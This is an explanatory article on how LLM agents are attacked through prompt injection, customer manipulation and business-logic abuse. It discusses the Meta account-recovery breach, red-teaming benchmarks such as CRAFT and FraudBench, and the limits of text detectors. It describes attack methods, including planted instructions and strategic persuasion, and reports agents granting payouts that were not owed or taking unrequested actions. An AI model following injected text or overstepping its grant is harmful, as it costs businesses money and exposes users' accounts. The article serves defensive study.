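# Security of LLM agents against business-logic abuse, multi-turn attacks and tool misuse

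## Agents, tools and permissions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, it can only produce text. An LLM agent combines a model with ordinary software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it proposes, such as looking up an order, sending an email or refunding a customer. The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses a working description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that uses external tools for "goal-directed tasks on behalf of a user". That covers everything from a chat assistant with a few functions to groups of agents that hand work to one another.

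Much of the research on language model security is about determining whether a given text is an attack. When an agent can move money or change accounts, a person can also get it to break the rules of the business that runs it, using requests that look like any other customer's. Whether this causes harm depends on what the agent's tools can do and what is checked before they run, so the subject draws as much on the older field of access control as on the study of language models.

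### The agent loop

An invented example will serve from here on. An online shop runs a refund assistant, a chat agent for its customers, with three tools: `find_order` looks up an order, `refund` pays back an amount on an order, and `change_email` replaces the email address on a customer's account. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The loop then runs like this:

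1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles one long text, the context. It contains the shop's instructions to the assistant, a description of the three tools and the customer's message.
2. The model takes the context as input and generates a continuation. This is either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request with a function's name and its arguments, such as `find_order(1042)`.
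3. The harness recognises the call, and ordinary program code runs the function against the shop's database.
4. The harness appends the result to the context (the item, the price, the date, any note stored with the order) and runs the model again on the longer text.

On the second pass, the model may propose `refund(1042, $45)`. On the third, it may propose a message telling the customer that the money is on its way, and then the loop stops.

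The model can act on a database or payment system only by generating text that requests a call. The code with access to the database or payment system can run the call or refuse it. Developers can therefore put an enforcement point, where an operation is allowed or blocked, between the request and its execution.

Text from many sources ends up in the same context. The note on order 1042 might come from the customer, a courier or an outside seller, and it reaches the model alongside the shop's own instructions. Tools return their content straight into the context, so the Frontier Model Forum counts a compromised tool as two threats, because it can both run malicious code and feed the model malicious text.

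### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Special markers in the context, known as role tags, separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that these roles are supposed to carry different levels of privilege. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the model may use tool results as information but should never follow instructions in them. But the tags are part of the same stream of tokens (words and word fragments) as everything else, and models respect this ranking only because developers train them to.

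SQL injection, named after the standard language for querying databases, looks similar. An attacker enters text in a web form, and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar fix to the telephone network in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel and whistling into a phone no longer had any effect on the network.

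In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. Both reach the model through the same channel. Labelling the data, or training the model to prioritise instructions, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

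Ye and colleagues looked for the distinction inside the models. They built "role probes", small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model is assigning to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five tags, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the tags. Then they applied the probes to text written the way users write. In one model, the style of the text affected the role assigned to it far more than the tag did. The probes gave such text a 99.7% probability of being user text when it carried the user tag, and an 87.6% probability when it was tagged as tool output, although the second figure should have been about zero.

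Agents also fail more often when this kind of confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out confidential data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but the probes measured confusion before the model generated anything, so the measurement predicts the failure.

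Training still provides some protection. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden, standard injected command. All but one of the models ignored the command at least 98% of the time, and the exception followed it in 26% of attempts. The researchers attribute the models' resistance to having memorised what common attacks look like, which would help little against an unfamiliar one.

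There is disagreement about whether this can be fixed. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem as programmers did with SQL injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that today's delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary", but treats better separation as a research goal. Possible approaches include typed regions of the context, blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions, and external policy engines that determine which content may authorise an action. Unlike the first two, policy engines move the boundary out of the model and into conventional software. David C similarly advises designers to constrain what the system can do, and not just to keep malicious content away from the model.

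### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. David C gives an example of indirect injection in a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate with no access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In the invented shop, a customer who tries to talk the assistant out of its instructions is attempting direct injection, while an outside seller who plants an instruction in an order note is attempting indirect injection.

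Text can have the same effect even when no attacker is involved. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) is about harmless text that resembles an instruction, such as to-do items, formatting hints and traces left by other software. Such text is common in documents and logs, and a model may act on it.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop the safety limits that its developer trained into it, for instance to answer a dangerous question it would normally refuse. Older wording in OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Ye and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the broader term, and count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the attacker's text impersonates a role with higher privilege. The first, narrower definition is useful for agents because it separates the developer's safety limits from a business's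 own rules. A refund assistant that pays out on a purchase from last year has broken the shop's rule without crossing any limit set by the model's developer.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Prompt injection topped its August 2026 list for LLM applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking comes from practitioners, so it is better evidence of what they worry about than of how often the attack succeeds.

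### Authentication, authorisation and grants

If the model cannot reliably distinguish commands from content, something else has to determine which actions are allowed. The terms computer security uses for this are half a century old.

Authentication establishes who is acting. Authorisation determines whether a given principal (any person, agent or service that can hold permissions) may perform a given operation on a given resource at that moment. A customer who logs in to a shop with the right password has been authenticated, but the shop should still refuse that customer a refund on a stranger's order. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of this vocabulary, says the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

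Under the shop's rules, the assistant may refund only orders that belong to the customer it is serving and are no more than 30 days old. A refund over $200 requires a manager, and no customer may receive more than $300 in refunds in a month.

Each rule requires different facts. Checking ownership requires the customer's verified identity and the order record, and checking the time limit requires a date. Enforcing the $200 limit requires the amount in the tool call and, for refunds over $200, a manager's decision. Enforcing the monthly limit requires the total of earlier refunds, which may not appear in the conversation.

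*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, sets out terms that fit this case well. A permission is a specific operation or access that a policy allows, and a policy is the written rules that an enforcement point applies. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. When the customer asks about the kettle, the grant reasonably covers finding that order and requesting its refund. It does not cover changing the account's email address. The assistant has a `change_email` tool, but having a tool does not by itself authorise its use. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. An example is the manager's decision on a refund above $200.

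Their distinction between influencing a decision and authorising it matters for prompt injection. Text that enters the context may supply facts without having any authority. For example, a courier's note that the parcel arrived crushed is a good reason to consider a refund, but a note that a manager has agreed to a $500 refund is not the manager's approval. Software that asks the manager, or checks a record that only managers can write, will not treat the note as approval, even if the model finds it convincing.

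### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and two of them run through nearly all the work on agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a program holds only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that it mainly "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". A refund assistant whose database account can read every order in the shop violates the principle, even if the assistant has never looked up the wrong order. In conventional software, a programmer can work out the necessary permissions from the code. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is harder with an agent, because it chooses its steps as it goes and different steps need different permissions. To settle a complaint about a kettle, the assistant could look up one order or read the customer's entire purchase history.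 Both may lead to the same correct refund, so completing the task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority.

Complete mediation is the principle that every access to a protected resource is checked. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from it that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. In the shop, for example, a customer who was entitled to a $200 refund on Monday may not be entitled to another $200 on Friday, because the two would total $400 and the monthly limit is $300. Agents make complete mediation harder because a single action can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call may not cover any of them.

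### A common vocabulary for the failures

OWASP maintains a list for agents as well as one for LLM applications. It worked with more than 100 experts on the current agent list, published on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), and the 2026 list for LLM applications refers to it (OWASP, 2026). The category names below come from the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The descriptions mostly condense those in *Agentic Security*, a talk by one of the project's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

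| Code | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Injected text redirects the agent's goals or plan |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Inherited credentials or loose delegation give the agent too much authority |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or models bring in harmful behaviour |
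| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted falsehoods distort the agent's later work |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much |
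| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

Microsoft says of OWASP's list that agentic failures are bad outcomes and rarely bad output. An unearned refund sent with a courteous message fits that description. The list's categories overlap, and their names can mislead. OWASP's definition of ASI02, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, covers an agent that "operates within its authorized privileges" but applies a tool in an unsafe or unintended way. In the ordinary sense, "tool misuse" also includes the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, which belongs under ASI03.

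Three failures can get past a check that looks only for hostile text:

- Business-logic abuse is the use of an application's working functions to reach an outcome that its rules forbid, such as a refund on a purchase 45 days old; no OWASP category bears its name, and ASI02 comes closest.
- A multi-turn attack does its harm through a sequence of messages or actions and not through any one of them, and it may fall under ASI01, ASI02 or ASI06 depending on whether the sequence shifts the agent's goal, chains its tools or corrupts its memory.
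- Tool misuse is the use of a tool for an effect that the person served may not cause, which is mostly a matter for ASI03, or did not ask for, which is mostly one for ASI02.

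## What business-logic abuse is

The term comes from web security and is older than language models. OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability* describes ways of using "the legitimate processing flow of an application" that harm the organisation behind it. Its examples include a seller that hands over a product before verifying the transaction, and a company where nobody reviews transactions above $2,000. Most website flaws are broken or missing defences, such as a login page that accepts a wrong password, but software with a business-logic flaw may do exactly what its programmers wrote. OWASP's rule of thumb is that if you have to understand the business to understand the vulnerability, it is probably a business-logic problem.

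MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, category 840 in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that automatic code analysis can miss these flaws because the operations involved produce no clear errors. In the invented shop, refunds on day 15 and day 45 run through the same code and return the same confirmation. The second is wrong only because it breaks the shop's 30-day rule.

MITRE and OWASP define business-logic flaws differently. MITRE's category includes weak password recovery and unverified ownership, along with flaws such as letting a user repeat an action that should happen only once. OWASP excludes authentication problems, and complains that people use the label for anything a scanner cannot find. In June 2025, OWASP published a ranked list for business-logic abuse, separate from its lists for LLM applications and agents. The list covers threats not specific to any one technology,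 according to SecurityBrief UK's *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list* (2025).

### Carrying the definition over to agents

For agents, the test set out earlier is whether working functions led to an outcome that the application's rules forbid. This test is slightly narrower than OWASP's, which requires harm to the organisation but does not require a broken rule.

On an ordinary website, programmers decide in advance which steps lead to a refund, and the code can check the date. In the refund assistant, the model chooses the function and fills in the arguments. If the 30-day rule appears only in the model's instructions, only the model enforces it. A customer can then break the rule by getting the model to propose the refund call, and lying about when the kettle arrived may be enough to do that.

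Several other failures can cost the shop the same money:

| Failure | Case at the refund assistant | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Business-logic abuse | A customer argues until the assistant refunds the customer's own 45-day-old order | Every function works, but the shop's rules forbid the result |
| Prompt injection | An outside seller plants an instruction in an order note, and the assistant follows it and pays a refund nobody requested | The term describes how the text takes effect, whatever the outcome |
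| Jailbreaking | A customer gets the assistant to write dangerous instructions that its developer trained it to refuse | The limit comes from the model's developer and would apply in any shop |
| Missing permission check | The `refund` function accepts any order number, and a customer collects the money for a stranger's order | The function is defective, and anyone can see that without knowing the shop's rules |
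| Honest model error | A customer asks in good faith, and the assistant misreads the date and refunds a 45-day-old order | Nobody set out to break a rule |

These can overlap. A customer might use direct prompt injection to get the 45-day refund, which would make the injection a means of business-logic abuse.

A missing permission check is harder to separate from business-logic abuse, because a date check inside `refund` would also have stopped the first case in the table. Under OWASP's rule of thumb, that case is business-logic abuse because paying out after 45 days is wrong only in a shop with a shorter limit, whereas paying out on a stranger's order would be wrong in any shop.

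Abuse and honest error can leave identical records in the database, since they differ in what the customer was trying to do. A test with dishonest customers measures both together, so researchers also need a test with cooperative customers, which measures error alone, to see what the dishonesty adds.

### The Meta account-recovery case

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant that would make account recovery "faster and simpler" for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram (Engadget, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*). On 31 May 2026, the company discovered that outsiders were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The breach began on 17 April, just over six weeks earlier, according to the filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The victims reportedly included the Obama White House account and the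 cosmetics chain Sephora.

Meta explained the fault in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June (*Incident Notification*, 2026). Someone locked out of an account could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address the person gave matched the one on the account. Because of "a bug in a separate code path", it did not, and it sent links to addresses unconnected with the account. Meta wrote that the assistant itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

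Meta said in a formal notice to a state regulator that resetting the password was enough to get in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported instead that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication. Meta's version deserves more weight because it was given formally to a regulator, although the company is not a neutral source.

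The Maine filing lists 20,225 people as affected, but news outlets interpreted that figure differently. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reported that Meta was notifying "at least" that many people. Infosecurity Magazine reported that all 20,225 users had their accounts compromised, while SecurityWeek noted that the true number could be smaller.

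Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably been entered by an outsider. Some of these may have been accounts that their owners were recovering, so Meta called its count for Nebraska an "upper bound", and "up to" is the better wording for its figures. The count leaves out accounts where an outsider reset the password but two-factor authentication blocked the login, so the number of reset links sent to the wrong person could be higher than the number of accounts taken over.

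Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attacks, called it an "extreme risk" to hand support or critical functions to an AI chatbot. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) called the chatbot a confused deputy and concluded that it appeared to have permission to change accounts "without being taught how to verify" that it was talking to the owner. Schneier's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) described hackers "convincing" the chatbot to let them in.

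The published facts support Meta on the immediate cause. A working address check would have prevented a reset link from going to an attacker's inbox, whatever the attacker told the assistant. Meta promised to repair that check before relaunching the tool, and its letter mentions no change to the model. Nothing in Meta's account suggests that the attackers had to persuade the assistant, so "convincing" probably overstates the role of the conversation. Teaching the model to verify owners would also have been a weak remedy, because attackers can manipulate a model's judgement in ways they can't manipulate a comparison of two addresses.

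The critics' diagnosis of a confused deputy is compatible with Meta's explanation, because the assistant could trigger password resets and did so for people who had no right to them. "Functioned as intended" is a narrow defence, because Meta chose to connect the assistant to the faulty code. Launching the assistant exposed the flaw only if an ordinary web form could not already reach the same code, which is unclear from Meta's letter.

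Under the definition used here, the case is a missing permission check rather than business-logic abuse, because the defect in the recovery function is clear without knowing Meta's business rules. MITRE's broader category would include it under weak password recovery. The case still shares an important feature with business-logic abuse. The tool was meant to handle requests for reset links from locked-out users, so a text filter had little to detect in the request itself.

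### How well agents follow company rules

Meta's assistant relied on code to apply the rule, whereas in tests with simulated customers the agent has to apply the rules itself.

Many of these tests are based on τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra launched in June 2024. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while a second language model played the customer. It included 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has only one correct final state of the database, so software can grade the agent by comparing the actual final state with the correct one. This method is fast and objective but misses some policy violations. For example, an agent can pass even if it processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

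The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy document. The airline's baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, a measure of consistency defined as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. They average these estimates over all tasks. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

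One of their experiments shows how a reasonable score can hide weak rule-following. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so the model could pass most of the same retail tasks without the policy.

Newer models complete most of these older tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85%, and that the company has corrected errors in the tasks. LLM Stats' score tracker, *Tau2 Retail*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on the retail tasks of the second version.

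In March 2026, Sierra added a harder banking domain, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports a best result of 25.5% at launch, or about 40% when the researchers gave the agent the documents it needed. GPT-5.5 later solved 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on each of four attempts. In the newest scores, from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

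The best agents still fail about half of the banking tasks, even though the test is about serving legitimate customers. In many of these failures, the agent leaves work unfinished but breaks no rule. However, Sierra also describes agents that complete the expected actions and then take others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

The software around the model also affects how well an agent follows procedures. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 703 simulated support conversations, an agent design with explicit control over the policy let GPT-4o-mini follow procedures better than the larger GPT-4o.

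### What changes when the customer is dishonest

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) turned τ-bench into a security test to measure how often a customer could get an agent to carry out a specific forbidden action. For the airline, they ran the original tasks with an agent that had no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and checked each difference by hand. They found 20 cases in which the customer wanted something the rules forbid. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which produced 30 more cases.

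The attacking system, CRAFT, is a group of language models that read the company's policy, plan an approach and conduct the conversation. Each case was run four times. With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT obtained the forbidden action in 70.0% of airline runs. A simulated customer who asked for it without any strategy obtained it in 42.5%. Most of CRAFT's successes might therefore have happened without a strategy, so the difference of 27.5 percentage points is a better measure of the strategy's effect than the 70.0% rate.

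Knowing the company's rules helped an attacker more than knowing how to attack language models. General-purpose attacks succeeded much less often than CRAFT. Emotional manipulation worked in 50.0% of runs and a well-known jailbreak in only 35.0%, a lower rate than simply asking. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component of CRAFT that analyses the policy, its success rate fell to 55.0%.

In the shop scenario, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in only 2.5% of runs, but against Qwen2.5-70B in 31.7%. The shop's rule was a single, clear requirement, while the airline's had many conditions and exceptions. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this only weakly suggests that simple rules are harder to get around.

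The researchers also tried three prompt-based defences. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply worked best, while telling it that the policy outranks the customer did little. Even against the best defence, CRAFT succeeded in more than 80% of cases over four attempts, averaged across five models. The models are all older, the cases are few and synthetic, and the attackers could read the full policy. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between a plain customer and a strategic one is a good reason to test agents with both.

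Zhang's *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) covered more industries with a simpler test. Five models each answered 100 manipulative messages from customers seeking concessions in 10 service settings. Adjusted for setting and grader, attack success rates ranged from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. Attacks succeeded by far the most often in airline support, at about 56%, compared with only about 2% in the second-hand marketplace. Zhang counted only the model's first reply, and the agents had no tools, so the study measures how often models agreed to a concession, not how often they completed a refund.

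*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a newer test, uses Sierra's banking domain, which includes tools and internal documents. It tests four agents once on each of 107 scenarios in which a caller tries to commit or enable fraud. The agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the scenarios safely, with Gemini 3.6 Flash scoring highest.

The four agents were better at ignoring planted instructions than at noticing that an ordinary banking request broke the rules. Each main type of fraud had nine scenarios, which gave 36 runs per type across the agents. They passed 27 of the runs involving prompt injection, 16 of those where customers made false claims about their own accounts, and 5 of those where the caller was moving money for criminals. One lesson Pai and Xian draw is that confirming a caller's identity does not establish that the caller's request is allowed.

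These results are preliminary. A language model graded the transcripts, and the planned automatic checks of tool calls and account changes were not yet in use. An agent could fail without moving any money, for example by giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a person. The test included no honest customers, so the scores do not show how many legitimate requests the agents would have refused. The four agents did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

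A pilot for *PersonaChatBench* (2026) suggests that rules with exceptions are more vulnerable to customer pressure than flat prohibitions. The benchmark includes customer-service cases in which simulated customers differ in how they talk, what they ask for and how they react to a refusal. In the pilot, which tested one model, this behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy "offered a route". The benchmark therefore keeps only customer-service cases of that kind, 132 in all, so its scores describe situations that customers can influence, not customer service in general.

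### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test closer to a real business, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, and some of them deliberately tested what they could get from Claudius.

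Employees used Slack messages to talk Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes and reducing prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers.

Customers' persuasion was only part of the reason the shop lost money. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Anthropic's finding that the steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying many metal cubes and selling them at a loss. Claudius had quoted prices without doing any research, which is closer to a mistake than to abuse, even if customers encouraged it.

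The discounts do not clearly fit the definition. Claudius had authority to set prices, and the published accounts do not describe any rule against discounts that it broke. OWASP's definition would cover them, because customers used a legitimate function in a way that cost the shop money. The narrower definition would cover them only if the owner had set a limit. A business that lets an agent bargain has to decide which discounts are too generous before anyone can call a customer's bargaining abuse.

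For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable but that people could still manipulate the agent. The models, tools and locations all changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one of them. The trials are evidence that real people will try to manipulate such an agent and that it can make money overall even when some of them succeed, but they do not measure how often abuse occurs.

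### Is this an old flaw under a new name?

MITRE records a debate over whether business-logic flaws were ever a new idea or just variations on well-known principles. In agents, too, these flaws are partly familiar. Meta's missing address check would have been a familiar mistake in any password-recovery system, and the established remedy of turning company rules into enforced checks still works. For example, if the invented shop's `refund` code enforced the 30-day limit using the date in the shop's own records, no customer could argue past it. But conversation changes how easily the flaw arises and how much effort it takes to exploit.

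On a conventional website, a refund page needs code that decides when to issue a refund. A shop that uses an agent can instead write the rule as a sentence in the agent's instructions. The rule then works only if the agent finds it and interprets it correctly. In Pai and Xian's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of scenarios safely when given the relevant policy documents, but 51.0% when it had to find them itself. The policy itself can also be ambiguous. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests retail agents on return requests of this kind, where there may be no single correct answer for a programmer to enforce.

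Customers also cannot talk a web form into an exception, as they can with human staff. Businesses often want staff to use discretion, for instance when a parcel arrives crushed a day after the deadline. An agent that can grant deserved exceptions has to judge the customer's story, and a dishonest customer can invent a more convincing one. The shop could remove all of the agent's discretion, but would then lose part of the reason for using an agent.

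Finally, a language model's output varies, so a customer can retry a refused request in a new conversation and may get a different answer. A form would refuse the same request every time. If an agent refused a forbidden refund 95% of the time, and each attempt were independent, a customer who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it at least once. A detector that examines each conversation separately might miss the repeated attempts, because each request could look ordinary on its own.

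Repeated attempts are not fully independent, because some cases are more vulnerable than others. In the airline cases of Nakash and colleagues, GPT-4o took the forbidden action for a customer who used no strategy in 42.5% of runs. If every case had been equally vulnerable, about 89% of them would have failed at least once in four runs. Only 12 of the 20 (60%) did, and the agent resisted all four times in the other eight. Against CRAFT, it resisted all four times in only three cases.

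## Why general-purpose detectors miss application-specific abuse

A shop that cannot rely on its assistant to refuse every forbidden refund might use a detector, a classifier that labels messages as attacks or harmless before the assistant reads them. Developers build general-purpose detectors without knowing the rules of any particular application. A bank, an airline and a shop can therefore all use the same detector, but it has no information about the shop's 30-day limit or who owns order 1042.

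### How a detector works

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that receives a single string of text and returns a score or a yes-or-no label. The detector keeps no record of earlier requests and receives nothing back from the model it protects. The surrounding software blocks any text labelled as an attack and forwards the rest unchanged.

To train a detector, developers collect texts, label each one as an attack or harmless, and adjust a small language model until its scores match the labels. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all much smaller than the models that run agents. Some researchers instead train a probe on the internal activity of a larger model, or ask a general-purpose language model to act as a judge.

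Whoever deploys the detector chooses a threshold, and the software treats any text that scores above it as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Describing a detector's performance therefore requires both its detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts it flags).

Detectors can screen what users type or what tools return. When a detector flags a tool result, the software drops the result or stops the task and asks a person, so a false alarm can prevent the agent from finishing a legitimate job.

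Training rewards any pattern that separates attacks from harmless examples, including patterns that have little to do with harm. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one word typical of attacks into harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, while comparable words that are not typical of attacks had no such effect.

### The argument from context

Suppose a customer logs in to the shop and writes: "The kettle in order 1042 arrived broken. Please refund it." The customer bought the kettle last week, so the assistant should probably issue the refund. If a stranger who has come across the order number sends the same message from a different account, the assistant should refuse.

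The detector receives the same string both times and returns the same score. At any threshold, it either blocks both requests or lets both through. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an action breaks the rules depends on who asked, for what purpose, after what history and under which permissions.
2. A general detector receives mainly text, which does not establish those facts.
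3. The same text can accompany a permitted action in one context and a forbidden one in another.
4. So no verdict based on the text alone is right in both contexts.

The stranger's request differs from the owner's in who is asking. The other facts can vary in the same way. Earlier refunds may have used up the customer's monthly limit, and a larger refund may or may not have a manager's approval. A customer whose coat didn't fit and one who has already worn the coat to a wedding can write identical return requests, and only their purposes differ.

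If a fraction q of the people who send a given message are not entitled to what they ask for, a detector that always gives that message the same label is wrong for q of the senders when the label is "harmless" and for 1 − q when it is "abuse". When q is one in a thousand, the detector makes the fewest errors by labelling the message "harmless", which is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the abuse.

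If dishonest customers write differently from honest ones on average, a detector could use the wording of refund requests to do better than chance. But dishonest customers choose their wording, and an ordinary refund request is easy to write, so the detector loses this advantage once they imitate honest customers.

The first premise also has exceptions. A request for instructions to make a biological weapon is unacceptable from any user of any application, so a detector can judge it from its text alone. Detectors are therefore better suited to stopping jailbreaks than business-logic abuse.

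A harmful request can contain no signs of an attack. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents build support agents from a fictional airline's documents, then tested those support agents on simulated customers. One ticket contained an overt injection demanding a $500 travel credit, and none of the support agents paid it, including 27 whose builders had left out the airline's rule against such injections. But when ineligible callers politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents issued payouts that the airline did not owe, even when they had the relevant rule. The injection result comes from a single ticket, and the study tested agents, not detectors.

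OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reaches a similar conclusion about systems that classify incoming text, comparing recognising a well-developed attack to recognising a lie, "often without necessary context".

### The execution context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the argument into a definition. They write the execution context at step t as

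C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

and treat security as "a relational property between an action and a context". The same refund call can be secure in one context and insecure in another. The six components are:

| Component | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| p | The user's prompt | The request to refund order 1042 |
| Tr_{t−1} | The actions so far and their results | The assistant's lookup of the order |
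| M_t | Memory, including the operator's instructions | The 30-day rule, if the shop wrote it there |
| E_t | The state of outside systems | The order date and this month's refunds |
| S_auth,t | The sources authenticated at this moment | The account that is logged in |
| G | A graph of which sources may access or influence which others | Whether this customer may act on order 1042 |

A detector that screens customers' messages receives only p. One that screens tool results also receives pieces of Tr_{t−1}, usually without the customer's request alongside them.

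An action is secure in this framework if it has four properties. *Task alignment* means the user's objective is permitted and the agent's actions so far serve it. *Action alignment* means the next action also serves that objective. *Source authorisation* means the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, and *data isolation* means information moves only where the permission graph allows.

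Checking these properties requires answers that no system can simply look up, so Siu and colleagues define five "oracle functions", which are idealised functions that always answer correctly:

- H_p takes the prompt and returns the user's objective, o₀.
- H_Tr returns 1 if the actions so far serve o₀, and 0 otherwise.
- H_a does the same for the next action.
- I identifies which inputs the agent treated as instructions.
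- L identifies where each input came from.

A real check can only approximate H_Tr, H_a and I. A language model can estimate H_Tr and H_a, for example by judging whether a refund fits the customer's complaint, but it may be inconsistent or open to manipulation. Approximating I is harder because it requires tracing an action through a neural network back to the text that caused it. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem, with only coarse methods available.

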